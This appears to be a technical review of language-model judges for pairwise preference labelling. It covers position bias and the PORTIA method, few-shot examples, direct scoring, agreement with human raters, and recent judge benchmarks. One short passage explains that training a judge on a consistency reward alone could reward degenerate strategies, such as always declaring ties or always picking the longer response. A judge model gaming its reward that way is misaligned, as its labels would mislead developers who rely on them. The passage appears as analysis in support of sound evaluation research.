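PORTIA first marks where it may cut each answer, at sentence boundaries in prose and syntactic breaks in code. It then cuts each answer into k pieces of roughly equal length and asks the judge for a verdict twice, once with A's pieces leading and once with B's. If the verdicts match, PORTIA returns that verdict. If they differ, it searches for the cuts that make corresponding pieces share the most words and asks the judge again in both orders. If the verdicts still differ, PORTIA gives no answer.

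Li and colleagues settled on k = 3, which divides each answer into three pieces. With 20 possible cuts in each answer, there are 190 ways to divide each one and 36,100 combinations to check. Checking them takes little compute because counting shared words requires no calls to the judge. Four pieces would raise the number of combinations to about 1.3 million.

The researchers gave each of six judges 1,920 inputs, built from the 80 questions, eight pairings of systems and three ways of asking for the verdict. The judge either named a winner, gave each answer its own score, or placed the pair on a single scale from 1 to 7. The table shows position consistency, in per cent, before and after PORTIA for five of the judges:

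| Judge | Named winner | Two scores | Single scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4 → 97.0 | 92.8 → 98.0 | 61.5 → 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1 → 88.6 | 39.2 → 54.8 | 78.9 → 98.6 |
| Claude 2 | 28.3 → 83.3 | 47.3 → 65.2 | 50.6 → 94.8 |
| Qwen | 63.1 → 78.1 | 52.7 → 71.1 | 8.1 → 9.4 |
| ChatGLM2 | 38.4 → 61.7 | 58.6 → 74.1 | 26.7 → 64.2 |

Every figure improved with PORTIA, but the way of asking for a judgement often mattered more. PORTIA raised GPT-3.5's figure by 16 points when it gave two scores, while switching to the single scale without PORTIA would have raised it by 40. No way of asking suited every judge, so a developer should test several before adding a more elaborate method.

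Some of the gain in consistency comes simply from having a second attempt. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would reach the same verdict in both orders half of the time. If it could try once more after a mismatch, it would be consistent on 75% of pairs without judging any better.

Agreement with people is therefore the more useful measure. On the 80 questions, it rose from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5 (seven questions), from 60% to 65% for GPT-4 (four questions) and from 6% to 48% for Claude 2. Qwen did not improve. Claude 2's starting figure is so low that most of its inconsistent verdicts must have been counted as disagreements, in which case greater consistency would raise agreement almost automatically.

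PORTIA cost 1.68 times as much as the plain method, while querying repeatedly and averaging over both orders cost 3.29 times as much. PORTIA also agreed with people slightly more often. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 with PORTIA agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of comparisons at less than a tenth of the price. That figure covers only pairs on which GPT-4 was already consistent, which tend to be easier.

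The method doesn't eliminate the preference for a position. The share of verdicts that went to the first answer moved closer to 50% for four of the five judges, though GPT-4's only fell from 62% to 61%. The fifth judge, ChatGLM2, went from 48% to 58%. Code was the most common source of failure, at 17% of the unresolved cases, probably because a program is hard to understand in alternating fragments. The same difficulty could arise with any principle that concerns a response as a whole, such as whether an argument is well organised.

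All of these judges are old models. In a later test on 640 questions, PORTIA raised GPT-4o's consistency from 93.5% to 98.8% when GPT-4o named a winner, and from 34.5% to 37.9% on the single scale. PORTIA can do little for a judge that is already consistent on well over 90% of pairs, and developers would have to check whether splitting the answers does more harm than good.

### Training the judge to be consistent

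Other researchers reduce bias by training the judge further. Cai and colleagues cite two such projects from 2026, one of which produced a judge called FairJudge. This approach is attractive because the training happens once, before labelling begins, and a judge with a small enough order effect would need only one call per pair.

Training a judge with a reward for consistency alone would encourage strategies that don't require good judgement. A judge that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always picks the longer response.

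Rewarding the judge only when it picks the correct response in both orders avoids part of this problem. A judge that always chooses the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair. If each correct verdict were rewarded separately, it would get half of the maximum reward, the same as random guessing gets on average. If both verdicts have to be correct, it gets nothing, while random guessing still gets a quarter on average. The stricter reward therefore penalises position bias more than random guessing.

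Training a judge to ignore response order requires pairs labelled with the better response, and the judge will learn any errors in the labels. If the labels favour long responses, the judge will favour them in either order. The order effect can also return on tasks that the training did not cover, so a trained judge still needs a swap test on the pairs it will label.

### Scoring each response alone

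A judge that sees only one response at a time can't be influenced by response order. It also needs fewer calls when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair of 20 systems on one question takes 190 calls, or 380 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each system's response separately takes 20.

Lee and colleagues used a judge to score summaries directly during reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained on pairwise labels from the same small judge. That judge had a strong position bias, so even its averaged labels must have been badly compressed. Avoiding the order effect may explain part of the gain, though the experiment cannot confirm this. Direct scoring also avoided a preference model that goes stale as the policy changes, which Lee and colleagues suggest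 is one reason for the improvement.

Scores also have weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge grading single answers may miss subtle differences between them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the developer changes the judge. Li and colleagues scored 80 cases on three numerical ranges and found that scores did not convert reliably between them, so an 8 out of 10 was not reliably equivalent to an 80 out of 100.

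A scoring prompt still contains other ordered lists, such as rubric levels or checklist criteria. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that language models are sensitive to the order of options in multiple-choice questions, and a list of rubric levels is much like a list of options. If listing the highest level first raised every score by half a point, the differences between responses would stay the same, provided the developer used one prompt for all of them. The shift would matter if the score had to pass a fixed threshold, or if it affected some kinds of response more than others. As with response order, a developer can test for this effect by reversing the list on a sample of responses and comparing the scores.

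## Few-shot examples: how they are chosen and what they change

All three founding studies tried few-shot examples, which are solved comparisons that a developer puts in the judge's prompt before the new one. The results ranged from a clear gain on one task to a loss of more than seven points on another.

### What an example can show

The simplest use of examples is to show the answer format, which matters most for a pretrained model without instruction training. After several comparisons that end in "(A)" or "(B)", such a model puts more of its probability on the two tokens whose probabilities the developer wants to compare. An instruction-tuned judge needs the examples less because it can usually learn the format from an instruction such as "output 1 or 2".

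Bai and colleagues also ran into a format problem when they had the assistant criticise and rewrite its own answers. It sometimes wrote a critique where a revision should have come, or the reverse, so they added uniformly formatted examples of both. Without examples, none of the chat models that Zheng and colleagues used as judges gave a badly formatted verdict on more than two of 80 pairs, so examples could do little to improve their formatting. With examples, Claude-v1's count rose from one to three.

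Examples can also make the criterion more precise. A solved pair in which a careful explanation beats a flat refusal settles a question that "less harmful" alone leaves open.

If the example includes written reasoning, the judge may copy its style. In a summarisation case from Lee and colleagues, a judge given no example wrote a short paragraph and wrongly claimed that one summary described the author's girlfriend as a college graduate. They then added an example that scored each summary out of ten for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a reason for each score. The judge followed the same scheme and didn't repeat the mistake. But the more orderly reasoning did not produce better labels across the whole sample, where agreement with human annotators went from 78.0% to 77.4%.

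A developer can test whether a judge uses its examples for format or also as a criterion by reversing the answer in every example and changing nothing else. If the verdicts hardly change, the judge was using the examples for format at most. If the verdicts move towards the reversed standard, it was also using the examples as a criterion.

### How the three studies chose their examples

Bai and colleagues wrote the example conversations and response pairs in advance and drew a principle for each example at random, independently of the principle for the pair being judged. They count the examples and the principles as the only human supervision of harmlessness in their method. Anyone who wants to know what standard the judge was given therefore has to read both, which the group has published.

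Because the principle was drawn separately, the answer to a pre-written pair presumably had to be right under any of the 16 principles, so the examples could not show two principles leading to opposite verdicts. A developer who wants the judge's verdicts to depend closely on the principle could show the same pair twice, such as the two responses about the electric bicycle, with a different principle and winner each time. It would take an experiment to find out whether this works.

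Lee and colleagues selected high-quality examples by hand to cover a range of topics. Their two examples for harmless dialogue have the answers 2 and 1, and the response to be picked is the longer one in the first example and the shorter one in the second. A judge could not match both answers by always choosing the same position or always choosing the longer text.

Zheng and colleagues used three examples, with one win for answer A, one win for answer B and one tie. The questions resembled those in MT-Bench. GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna wrote the answers, and GPT-4 wrote the judgments. When GPT-4 was also the judge, the examples could demonstrate a format and reinforce the standards it already applied, but any new information about what people prefer could come only from the researchers' choice of which judgments to include.

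### Agreement with people, with and without examples

Lee and colleagues measured agreement with human annotators for prompts with no examples, one example and two examples:

| Task and prompt | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, base | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| Summarisation, detailed | 77.4% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Summarisation, detailed with reasoning | 78.0% | 77.4% | 76.8% |
| Helpful dialogue, base | 67.8% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
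| Helpful dialogue, detailed | 67.6% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, detailed with reasoning | 67.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Harmless dialogue, base | 69.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Harmless dialogue, detailed | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Harmless dialogue, detailed with reasoning | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

They also tried eight examples on summarisation with the detailed prompt, and agreement fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. They checked that every prompt fitted within the judge's context length, so none was truncated.

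Two of these changes are clearly larger than sampling error, which again depends on how often the two prompts lead to different verdicts. With 3,500 pairs, the loss of 7.6 points with eight examples would be more than two standard errors even if every verdict had changed. The gain of 2.7 points on harmless dialogue with the base prompt is also more than two standard errors unless the verdicts differ on more than about 64% of pairs, which seems very unlikely for two such similar prompts.

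The gain of 1.5 points with the detailed harmlessness prompt is probably real too, since it passes if the verdicts differ on fewer than 20% of pairs. The loss of 1.0 points on helpful dialogue passes only if they differ on fewer than 9%, and the loss of 0.4 points on summarisation with the base prompt only if they differ on fewer than about 1.4%. Neither loss is convincing by itself, but all six comparisons between zero and two examples on summarisation and helpful dialogue show a loss, which makes a small real loss more likely than no effect.

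To check whether poorly chosen examples had caused the losses, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation test ten times with the base prompt, each time adding a different random example. The best of the ten reached 76.1%, the same as the prompt without examples. If a random example were as likely to help as to hurt, ten trials without a gain would happen only about once in a thousand times. On this sample, a single example usually made the result slightly worse.

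### Why only harmlessness gained

Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge may already have understood summarisation and helpful dialogue well enough that examples were unhelpful or distracting. This is hard to reconcile with their view that summarisation is complex enough to benefit from detailed instructions. If detailed instructions could improve on the base prompt, good examples should have helped somewhat too, but with two examples agreement fell from 76.1% to 75.7%. A better explanation may be that one or two solved cases are a poor way to convey what makes a good summary, because each case has many features and the judge can't identify which of them decided the answer.

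Unlike the prompts for the other two tasks, the harmless dialogue prompt asks for the *most harmful* response. A judge could miss this, but a solved example shows which response to name. Even occasional misreadings could explain the result. Suppose the judge agrees with annotators on 72.1% of pairs when it reads the question correctly, and on 27.9% when it reads it backwards. Misreading 6% of the questions would lower agreement to 69.4%, the figure without examples.

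The results with reasoning don't fit either account well. If examples only corrected a misreading, and written reasoning gave the judge another chance to read the question correctly, agreement with reasoning but no examples should have been close to 72%. It was 70.1%, and adding two examples lowered it to 69.2%. Perhaps the judge's reasoning got worse when it had to imitate the examples, but the study did not test this. A developer could test the misreading explanation by asking for the less harmful response instead and checking whether the benefit of the examples disappears.

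Based on these measurements, the researchers used two examples for harmless dialogue and none for the other two tasks when they labelled the training data for their main experiments.

### More consistent verdicts without better agreement

Zheng and colleagues wanted to remedy position bias, so they tested their three examples on the 80 pairs of nearly identical answers from their swap test. The table converts their percentages into numbers of pairs.

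| Judge and prompt | Consistent | Favours first answer | Favours second answer | Format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 52 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 62 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 37 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 44 | 13 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude-v1, no examples | 19 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude-v1, three examples | 51 | 17 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, a gain of ten pairs. That gain is more than two standard errors if fewer than about 25 pairs in total switched between consistent and inconsistent. Claude-v1's improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

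The researchers point out that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. GPT-4 may have declared more ties in both orders. The two answers in each pair came from the same model and were sometimes indistinguishable even to people, and one of the three examples was a tie. If that example made GPT-4 more likely to call ties, its consistency would rise even if it got no better at telling good answers from bad ones. The published figures don't separate consistent ties from consistent wins.

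Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often with examples in its prompt as without them. The longer prompts made each call four times as expensive, so they left the examples out of their main experiments. They were also unsure whether examples would introduce new biases.

The GPT-3.5 results suggest that few-shot examples changed which position the judge favoured. Without examples, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer on 40 pairs and the second on one, but with them it favoured the second more often than the first. All three judges moved towards the second answer, and how far each moved depended on how strongly it had favoured the first.

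### When the examples' answers tilt the verdict

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described two effects in GPT-3 that could produce such a shift. The model tended to repeat the answer most common among its examples, and it favored the answers nearest the end of the prompt. The second effect, recency, could outweigh the first. In a sentiment task, GPT-3 answered "negative" most of the time after seeing three positive examples followed by a negative one.

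A judge's examples can likewise make it lean towards (A) before it has compared the new responses, if most of them end in "(A)" or the last one does. Zheng and colleagues used a balanced set, with one win for A, one win for B and one tie, and their description lists them in that order. If the prompt used the same order, the last example with a winner favoured B, and recency would help explain why every judge moved towards the second answer.

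In log-odds, the tilt adds to the order effect. Let c be the push that the examples give towards whichever response comes first. The log-odds of response A are then

s + b + c when A stands first

s − b − c when A stands second

where s is the judge's underlying preference and b is its order effect. If b is 1 and c is −1, they cancel, and the judge looks free of position bias. That balance is fragile, because b changes with the task, and on a task where b is 0 the same examples would create a bias towards second place. GPT-4's nearly even split of 8 and 10 pairs could be a balance of this kind.

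Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes both b and c, provided that the examples stay the same in both passes. Reversing the responses in the examples for the second pass brings c back. Suppose s = 0.7, b = 1 and c = 0.5. With the same examples in both passes, the log-odds of A are 2.2 and −0.8, which average to 0.7. If the developer reverses the examples for the second pass, they favour the second position, which is where A appears in that pass. The log-odds become 2.2 and 0.2, with an average of 1.2, and the label for A rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

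Lee and colleagues averaged the results from both orders of the responses, so a constant bias toward one position would not have changed which response won. Such a bias therefore can't easily explain the drops in agreement in their table.

### A balanced set of examples

Balancing the answers across few-shot examples is easier for pairwise judging than for most tasks. The developer can change an example's answer from A to B by swapping the two responses, unless the answer is a tie. When the task is classifying film reviews, the developer has to find another review to change the answer from positive to negative.

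Random selection doesn't guarantee a balance of answers in a short prompt. If each answer is equally likely, four random examples will all have the same answer one time in eight, and will split three to one half of the time. Setting the order of the responses in each example by hand is easy and avoids both problems.

The content of the examples needs balancing too. If the longer response wins in every example, the judge may take length as the criterion. Four examples are enough to separate length from position:

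| Example | Answer | Winning response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Longer |
| 2 | B | Longer |
| 3 | A | Shorter |
| 4 | B | Shorter |

For harmlessness, refusals could replace length in the last column, so that a refusal wins in two examples and a careful answer in the other two. Balancing position, length and refusals together would take eight examples, and the summarisation result is a reason to be cautious about prompts of that size. A developer with room for only four should balance position and whichever feature is most likely to mislead the judge.

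A recency effect remains because some example has to come last. Rotating the four examples so that each comes last for a quarter of the pairs spreads this effect across the dataset. Each pair should keep the same example order in both passes, for the reason given above.

A developer can also measure the remaining tilt. Zhao and colleagues gave the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and used the resulting probabilities to correct its answers. A natural equivalent for a judge is to show it the same response twice. The preference s is then zero, so the log-odds of (A) come entirely from the order effect and the examples. Comparing these log-odds with and without the examples gives an estimate of c. This works only if the judge has to choose a winner, because it will probably declare a tie if allowed to. The tilt on identical responses may also differ somewhat from the tilt on real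 pairs.

### Many examples and similar examples

Lee and colleagues saw the loss with eight examples in a 2023 model whose input was limited to 4,096 tokens. Later models accept far longer prompts, so they can be given dozens or hundreds of solved cases. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tried this with GPT-4o. The model scored single answers from 1 to 10, so the results apply only indirectly to choosing between two responses.

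GPT-4o scored Llama 3 70B's answers to school mathematics problems. Without examples, nearly half of the scores changed between two evaluations. The researchers then added up to 128 examples, drawn at random for each of 200 test questions. Some prompts included a rating and a written reason for every example, while others consisted mainly of questions and answers without any evaluation. Repeated scores matched more often as the number of evaluated examples grew, but adding unevaluated ones had almost no effect. The improvement evidently came from showing how answers had been scored, rather than from adding more text about similar problems.

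GPT-4o wrote the example evaluations itself, without any examples to guide it. Seeing its own earlier scores may simply have given it a fixed point of reference, which made its later scores more consistent. To measure quality as well as consistency, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the evaluations written with and without examples. It preferred those written with many examples, even after the researchers combined its verdicts from both presentation orders, but no human rated the evaluations. Because the mathematics problems have known answers, checking whether correct solutions received higher scores would have been a stronger test.

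At 256 and 512 examples, consistency stopped improving, although GPT-4o still rated the evaluations as better. Going from eight examples to 128 made the prompt about 14 times as long, so even the useful part of the range takes a lot of compute.

A developer can choose more relevant examples instead of adding more. In retrieval, a program converts every labelled pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, does the same for the new pair, and puts the closest matches into the prompt. A question about medication would then come with labelled pairs about medication. This should help most where the criterion depends on the subject, such as when a good medical answer needs a warning that would be pointless in a recipe.

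Retrieval makes the balance of answers harder to control, because each new pair brings different examples. The retrieved examples may also share an accidental feature, such as winners that all came from the same system. The developer can still balance the A and B answers by swapping the order of responses, and can reject a set in which the longer response always wins. When the judge is being tested, retrieval can reveal the answer if the labelled collection contains the test pair or a near copy of it. *MedUPS*, a medical study discussed below, avoided this by drawing its examples from a separate pool and keeping them out of the evaluation.

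### Examples for judges that reason

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to improve small judges, testing Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. They showed each pair in both orders and supplied three, five or seven examples with correct answers. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent, with a simple average over the four categories. The last column gives the computation relative to the plain prompt.

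| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| Five examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
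| Thinking mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Examples clearly improved accuracy here, and the first three produced about two thirds of the total gain. But turning on the model's built-in reasoning (thinking mode) improved accuracy more than twice as much as the examples did, with less than a quarter of the computation. A written rubric matched seven examples with about a sixth of the computation, though it had an advantage because the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark.

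Compared with reasoning, examples help most in the safety category. Seven examples raised accuracy there by 10.2 points for the smallest model, 8.2 for the middle one and 7.5 for the largest, while thinking mode never added more than 3.5. This resembles the earlier result on harmless dialogue. Jayarao and colleagues describe safety as applying a specific policy. A judge can't work out a developer's policy through more reasoning, so it has to be given rules or examples.

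The researchers conclude that rubrics do better than thinking mode on safety at every model size, but their figures contradict this for the smallest model. Its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with the rubric and rose to 58.0% with seven examples. A very small judge may be able to imitate solved cases but not apply written rules, although 58% is not far above guessing.

The computation figures assume that the model processes the examples again for every pair. Software that stores and reuses the processed beginning of a prompt can avoid much of this work when the examples are always the same, but less of it when they are retrieved or rotated.

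The published table has no row for examples combined with thinking mode, the combination that matters most for judges of 2026. The closest evidence comes from medical diagnosis. *MedUPS* (2026) found that, on uncommon cases, five examples showing only the answer lowered accuracy for every open model and both frontier versions in the test. Accuracy fell most for the models that reasoned most without examples. According to the study, the bare answers probably led the models to reason less and reply sooner. The researchers did not try examples with written reasoning, so the result applies only to examples without it. Diagnosis is also a different task from comparing responses, but answer-only examples could likewise shorten the reasoning of a judge that normally reasons at length.

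Some recent work has moved the examples out of the judge's prompt. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) has language models write short programs that compare responses. It shows those models labelled pairs drawn at random from a validation set, to give them a sense of the data they are writing for. When a language model compares the responses directly, the study's prompt contains only the question, the two responses in random order and a request for a verdict with a justification.

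## Agreement with human raters across tasks and models

Agreement is the share of pairs on which a judge and a person choose the same response. Earlier sections used it to compare prompts on the same pairs, which is straightforward. A single figure, such as 78% agreement, is harder to interpret because whether it is good depends on how often people agree with each other and how the study treats ties.

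### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that guesses between two responses will match a human rater about half of the time. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the response that people prefer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that ignores the text and picks the first response with probability q will match the human on q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 of the pairs, whatever q is. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56, and 64% gives 0.28.

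The result changes if the labels refer to systems instead of positions. Suppose the judge and the rater each prefer system X to system Y on 80% of pairs. Two raters who independently chose X at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. The same 78% agreement then gives a kappa of only 0.31, because most of the agreement comes from both preferring X overall.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, the model judges agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons on average, but their mean kappa was 0.39. With balanced labels, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.56. The judges may therefore have agreed more about which model was better overall than about which prompts the other model handled better. That is acceptable for an evaluator who only wants a ranking, but a developer who trains on individual labels needs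 those prompts to be labeled correctly too.

### The limit set by human noise

Even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with a human rater, because raters make mistakes. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and two people each find it with probability q and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

human agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two raters are equally accurate, and that their errors and the judge's are independent. If the raters agree on 75% of pairs, each is right on about 85%, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them on about 85%. A judge that agreed with a rater on 75% of pairs would be about as accurate as one rater, and a judge that reached 78% would be right on about 90% of pairs.

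This calculation spreads the errors evenly, which makes the ceiling as high as it can be. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half of the pairs and people split evenly on the other half. Two people again agree on 75% of pairs. But on the divided half, no judge can match a single rater more than half of the time, so the best possible judge also reaches 75%. In general, if two people drawn from the same group agree on a share h of pairs, the best possible agreement with one of them lies between

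h and (1 + √(2h − 1))/2

Finding out where it lies takes several ratings of each pair. Raters can also share a mistake. If most of them favor longer responses, they will agree with each other, and a judge that ignores length will agree with them less often.

The same judge scores higher when compared with a majority vote than with a single rater. In the first example, a judge exactly as accurate as one rater agrees with a single rater on 75% of pairs and with the majority of five raters on 84%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judges agreed with the human majority more than individual annotators agreed with each other. The researchers warn that the two figures are not symmetric, because only the judges were compared with a majority.

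*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made a fairer comparison, though a small one. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Because the experts agreed so rarely, even a perfect judge could not have matched them more than 70% of the time. The judge's confidence interval is 54% to 80%, so the experiment can't establish that the judge was better than an expert.

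### Results from 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues tested language models as judges on 438 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy rose with the size of the judge, up to 52 billion parameters. They compared these judges with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and concluded from the trend that judges above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models. The researchers set the right answers themselves, so the test measures agreement with them rather than with a panel of raters.

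The best prompts of Lee and colleagues reached 78.0% on summarisation, 69.1% on helpful dialogue and 72.1% on harmless dialogue. On summarisation, agreement depended heavily on the size of the judge:

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa with balanced order |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 0.56 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 0.48 |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 0.25 |

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's 78.0% with an earlier estimate that human annotators of the same dataset agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs, and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms. The comparison favours the judge, because its summarisation sample included only pairs with confident human ratings (1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale), and people probably agree more often on such pairs. For example, if two annotators agreed on 90% of the clear half of a dataset and 60% of the other half, their overall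 agreement would be 75%. A judge that scored 78% on the clear half would exceed that overall figure but be 12 points below the annotators on the same pairs.

Lee and colleagues did not filter the dialogue pairs in this way, which may partly explain the lower agreement on them. They also observed that many responses in the harmless dialogue task are equally safe and therefore hard for people to rank. When they evaluated finished assistants on that task, they asked people to rate each response separately as harmless or harmful.

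The best-known claim that language model judges match people comes from Zheng and colleagues, who measured agreement in two ways. The first measure included ties, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses. The second included only votes in which both the model and the human picked a winner. Random guessing would give about 33% agreement on the first measure and 50% on the second.

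| Raters compared | With ties | Winners only |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question: GPT-4 and human | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, first question: two humans | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: GPT-4 and human | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: two humans | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and visitor | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 and visitor | 54% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude and visitor | 53% | 84% |

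On the first question, GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 85% of 859 votes, and humans agreed with each other in 81% of 479. The difference is slightly less than two standard errors even if the votes are treated as independent, and they are not, because they concern the same 80 questions. On follow-up questions with ties included, the humans were one percentage point ahead. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a human rater about as often as another human did, and neither was clearly ahead overall. Human agreement of 81% puts the ceiling for a judge's agreement with human raters somewhere between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4's 85% may or may not leave much room for improvement.

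Excluding ties makes an indecisive judge look better. On Chatbot Arena, Claude seems almost as good as GPT-4 when ties are excluded, but that measure covers 48% of Claude's comparisons, against 63% of GPT-4's. Across all comparisons, Claude named the same winner as the visitor about 40% of the time and GPT-4 about 55%. The choice of measure still matters with newer models. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, three judges agreed with one another on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties included and 82% to 91% with ties excluded.

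Agreement also depends on which systems the responses come from. For pairs of systems with similar win rates, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of decided votes, and this rose to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The MT-Bench systems differed widely in quality, so many comparisons were easy. A developer who labels two responses from the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

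When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the original disagreement was therefore human error, though some raters may have changed their choice because the explanation was persuasive rather than because GPT-4's verdict was better.

### Current judges on questions with a checkable answer

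JudgeBench, a benchmark from 2024, consists of pairs in which one response solves a problem correctly and the other does not, so the labels need not depend on anyone's taste. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), 350 of its pairs come from GPT-4-class models and 270 from Claude-3-class models, and the two responses in a pair differ little in surface quality. *RTLC* (2026), which tests a prompting method on the benchmark, says the labels rest on external verification, not crowdsourcing. Noise in human ratings therefore doesn't limit a judge's score, and a perfect judge would score 100% apart from any faulty labels.

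*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models as judges on pairs from 17 public sources, including JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It measured agreement on 11,765 pairs with a labeled winner. The table shows seven of the judges. The correct answers come from the benchmark in the first three columns and from human raters in the last three.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | Arena votes | Anthropic dialogue | Summaries |
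|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 93.5% | 92.4% | 64.5% | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 65.4% | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 67.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% | 87.7% | 92.1% | 59.1% | 62.2% | 59.7% |
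| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 58.5% |
| Average of all 21 | 73.2% | 84.6% | 87.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 60.3% |

These figures come from the study's own samples, so they are not comparable with the benchmarks' public leaderboards. The JudgeBench sample has only 154 pairs, which gives a standard error of two to four points. The study also leaves out the strongest commercial models.

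Judges have improved at recognising correct answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of responses in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in only three trials when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out without seeing the responses. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a judge that scores 93.5% on JudgeBench has evidently overcome much of this weakness.

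RewardBench no longer separates good judges from mediocre ones. Ten of the 21 judges scored between 91.7% and 93.1% on it, including Llama-4-Maverick, which did poorly on JudgeBench. GPT-4o had already reached 90.5% in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Scores on RewardBench 2 are still spread out, but the top ones are also clustered near 94% on this sample.

Checking whether a response follows its instructions is harder. On 202 pairs from IF-RewardBench, which tests this skill, the 21 judges averaged 54.7%. Kimi-K3 scored highest at 73.8%, and nine judges scored below 50%. A judge that scores well on mathematics or factual questions may therefore still fail to detect a missed word limit or an omitted item.

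Judges also differ widely on long conversations. *RankJudge* (2026) builds pairs of multi-turn conversations, each based on a reference text, and makes one conversation in each pair unambiguously worse. The best and worst of its 21 judges were nearly 1,200 Elo points apart, which on the usual scale corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1. Several open models ranked above commercial ones. The weaker judges were also strongly biased toward detecting certain types of failure, so a judge's average score could hide a type of error it nearly always misses.

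Evidence on safety is more limited. Cao and colleagues asked each judge separately which response was more harmful, and two judges gave the same answer 91.5% of the time even when they disagreed about which response was better overall. This indicates that current models share a notion of harm. It doesn't show that people share that notion, or how much weight harm should get against helpfulness.

### Larger and newer models

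Cao and colleagues included seven sizes of Qwen3.5, so Lee and colleagues' size comparison can be repeated within one recent model family. The two largest models use only 10 and 17 billion of their parameters per token.

| Parameters | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.1% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 40.8% |
| 2 billion | 56.5% | 67.1% | 51.6% | 55.8% |
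| 4 billion | 81.2% | 89.6% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| 9 billion | 80.5% | 88.4% | 61.4% | 60.9% |
| 27 billion | 88.3% | 92.0% | 65.1% | 62.6% |
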